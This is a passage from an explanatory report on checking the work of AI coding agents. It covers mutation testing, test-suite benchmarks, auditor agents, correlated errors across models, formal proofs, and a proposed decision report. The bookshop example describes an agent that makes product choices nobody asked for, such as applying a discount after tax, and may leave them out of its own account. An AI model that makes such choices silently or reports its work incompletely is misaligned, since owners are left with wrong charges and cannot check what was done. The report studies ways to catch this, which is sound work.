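Agents' own tests catch many planted faults but also miss many. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) planted 1,962 faults in code that agents had changed on SWE-bench Verified. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, and the benchmark's hidden tests caught 77.1%. Only 5.2% of the faults were caught by the agents' tests but missed by both the hidden tests and the earlier versions of the test files.

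Writing tests for a whole application is harder. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line programs, but not the code, and asked for a full set of tests for each. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 55.5% of the planted faults, averaging $10.56 and 37 minutes per program. GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%, averaging $2.18 and 12 minutes, and the other four models' tests each caught less than 40%.

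The agents evidently understood the specifications, because the best ones could use the same documents to write programs that passed over 90% of the reference tests. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol also run the finished program raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so unclear wording doesn't explain the gap either. The model's test suites were about a fifth the size of the reference suites and often left out combinations of inputs. For example, one specification required a search command to accept several files. GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one, so its tests missed a fault that made the program ignore the second file.

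These faults were unusually hard to catch, since 73% of them made exactly one reference test fail. But the specifications were much more detailed than those most agents get. When the researchers replaced them with the developers' own documentation for 30 programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

### Using the missed faults to write better tests

A planted fault that no test catches shows where the tests are weak. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) used such faults to improve test suites. One model wrote the first tests, then a "critic" model received the faults those tests missed and wrote more tests to catch them. The critic's tests caught an average of 78% of those faults (confidence interval 59–94%). In a related experiment, most of these loops cost well under a dollar per file, compared with about ten cents for a single set of tests.

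The main experiment covered only four Python files, but *LoLBench* (2026) reports a similar effect on large software systems. Agents wrote tests for the faults that the original tests missed, which raised the share of 1,688 faults caught from 61% to 96%. Both studies measured the gain on the same faults the new tests were written to catch, so the gain on other mistakes could be smaller.

The main drawback of mutation testing is the computing time it takes. If a project's tests take one minute and the tool plants 500 faults, running all the tests for each fault takes more than eight hours. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), a guide for practitioners, warns that these checks are likely to be the slowest part of a large test suite. Running several checks at once is awkward because the planted faults can interfere with each other unless each run has its own copy of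 the code.

Some planted faults also don't change how the program behaves, so no test can catch them. If the function subtracted the discount only when it was above zero, changing "above zero" to "zero or above" would have no effect, because subtracting zero leaves the price the same. The owner therefore shouldn't insist on a score of 100%. A practical compromise is to plant faults only in the code that handles money and have an agent explain any that the tests miss.

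### An agent that looks for failures

A second agent can also look for inputs that make the existing code fail. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 20,375 programs that people had submitted to AtCoder, a programming contest site. All of them had passed AtCoder's official tests.

For each of 106 problems, an agent received the problem description and one correct solution, and wrote up to 50 test inputs. It didn't see the official tests or the programs it was checking. Codex's inputs exposed 589 faulty programs, or 2.9% of the total. Together, five agents exposed 906, or 4.4%. These results show that agents can find faults that established tests have missed. Human contestants wrote the programs, so the percentages aren't error rates for agents.

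Much of the method was checking that the apparent failures were real. The researchers ran each input through eight accepted solutions to establish the right answer and used a separate program to reject inputs that the problem didn't allow. This second check removed 1,094 submissions from the combined results and left 906. Human reviewers examined a sample of 203 findings and overturned none.

The agents' tests caught 91.9 to 93.2% of the programs that AtCoder had rejected, slightly less than the official tests' 93.6%. The agents' tests therefore work better as an addition to the official tests than as a replacement.

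Being able to run the tests helped the model catch faulty programs. In a smaller comparison on newer problems, it caught 90% of the known faulty programs when working as an agent and 67% when it had to write its test inputs in a single reply.

The bookshop doesn't have eight correct versions of its discount feature to compare, but an attacking agent can still look for results that are wrong under any sensible rule, such as an order with a negative total or a refund larger than the payment. For other cases, someone has to decide what the right result is. *TestJack* uses a reviewer agent to compare each new test with the original instructions and decide whether to keep it. That should remove some unfounded complaints, but the reviewer can't determine the correct tax rule if the instructions don't mention it.

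### Is a different model an independent judge?

Teams often use a model from another company to check an agent's work, hoping that it will make different mistakes. Its mistakes differ somewhat, but they overlap with the agent's much more than an independent judge's would.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people wrote the same missile-defence program, but had coding agents write it, using various models, five harnesses and three programming languages. Forty-eight versions passed an initial check, and the researchers ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, calculating the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle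 containing them.

Having three versions vote on each answer still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. But one very bad version accounts for more than half of the failures by single versions, and voting easily corrects a single bad version. Voting did little about mistakes that versions shared. At the 95th percentile, single versions failed on 429 inputs and groups of three on 419.

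*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of mixing models on 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the reliability gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with 24% for five programs from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, where checking one program against another would be most useful.

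Models also share mistakes outside coding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Voting among models can also be less accurate than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

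It is unclear whether better models will make more independent errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In Nogueira and colleagues' coding experiment, stronger models had failure patterns less like those of other models. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and most of the models they tested are now old.

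Combining tests written by different models has also had mixed results. In *TestSuiteBench*, combining three models' tests caught 59% of faults, only slightly more than the 54% caught by the best single model's tests. In the AtCoder study, five agents together found 54% more faulty programs than Codex alone, but running Codex again might have produced some of that gain.

Otterson compared critics directly and found that a critic from a different company than the first model caught about 18 percentage points more of the surviving faults than a critic from the same company. Technical failures in one of the set-ups account for part of this difference. An earlier analysis had found an overwhelming difference, but almost all of it came from a limit that cut off the wordier model's replies.

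Disagreement between models is more useful to the bookshop owner than agreement. If one model applies the discount before tax and another applies it after, the owner learns that the order still has to be decided.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). A *machine-checked proof* covers every input. Someone writes a precise mathematical statement of what the code must do, and the agent writes a proof that the code does it. A small, trusted program then checks each step of the proof, so the owner doesn't have to trust the agent that wrote it.

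In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues measured how often models could prove that code they had written met a formal specification. Each task was a single function with the specification provided, and the model had up to 50 attempts at a proof. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 29 of 189 tasks in one benchmark and 1 of 153 in another. GPT-5.1 succeeded on 35 tasks in the first and 1 in the second. Both models are several versions old, so current ones can probably prove much more.

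When a proof failed, the models had up to 50 attempts to prove that the code was wrong, but never succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.6, 113 of the 189 functions in the first benchmark passed their tests but were not proved correct or incorrect. Many of these may be correct, so a missing proof is only weak evidence of a fault.

A proof also shows only that the code meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. If the specification applies the discount after tax, the agent can prove that the shop charges €110 for the €100 order, even though the owner wanted €108. Proofs are most useful for rules that the owner can judge without knowing the code, such as "a refund never exceeds what the customer paid for the book". The shop's old refund code pays back the list price, so no correct proof could show that it follows this rule.

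Someone still has to translate the sentence into formal language correctly. *Property-based testing* takes less work. The computer generates many random orders and checks the rule on each. This can miss rare cases, but it would quickly find large refunds on discounted orders.

### A decision report for the morning after

None of these checks tells the owner which product decisions the agent made overnight. The run could end with a short decision report that gives each choice, the alternatives, the reason and the cost of reversing it. The format resembles a notation that Aporia borrows from design research, which records questions, options and the criteria for choosing between them. For the discount codes, it might look like this:

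| Choice | Alternative | Reason | Cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discount comes off after tax, so a €100 order with a €10 code costs €110 | Before tax, for a total of €108 | No rule in the request or the project | A small code change, plus €2 back to each customer who has already paid |
| Customers can combine codes | One code per order | Nothing in the request forbids it | A small code change, but the shop can't easily cancel discounts on paid orders |
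| Refunds still return the list price | The customer's share of what they paid | The agent left the existing refund code unchanged | A moderate code change, but the shop can't easily reclaim money it has paid out |

The owner can spot the mistake from the amounts in the first row without reading any code. Each row should also link to the relevant code and to a test that would fail under the alternative, so a developer can confirm the agent's account.

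Asking the agent to list its decisions at the end probably isn't enough, because it may not have noticed making them. Mitsui's model found the gap far more reliably when it looked only at the requirement, so it would be better to have a separate agent list the open questions in the request before the run, then read the code afterward to see how the first agent answered each one. The separate agent would also have to look for choices that came up during the work and run examples to check the answers.

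There seem to be no published trials of such a report. Lopopolo's team kept decision logs during complex work, but there is no comparison to show whether the logs helped. The Aporia study offers some indirect support, since its participants returned to the Decision Bank to check what they had decided. However, they had made those decisions themselves, whereas the bookshop's owner would be reading about someone else's choices for the first time. The report should therefore be short, even if the harmless choices have to go in a separate file.
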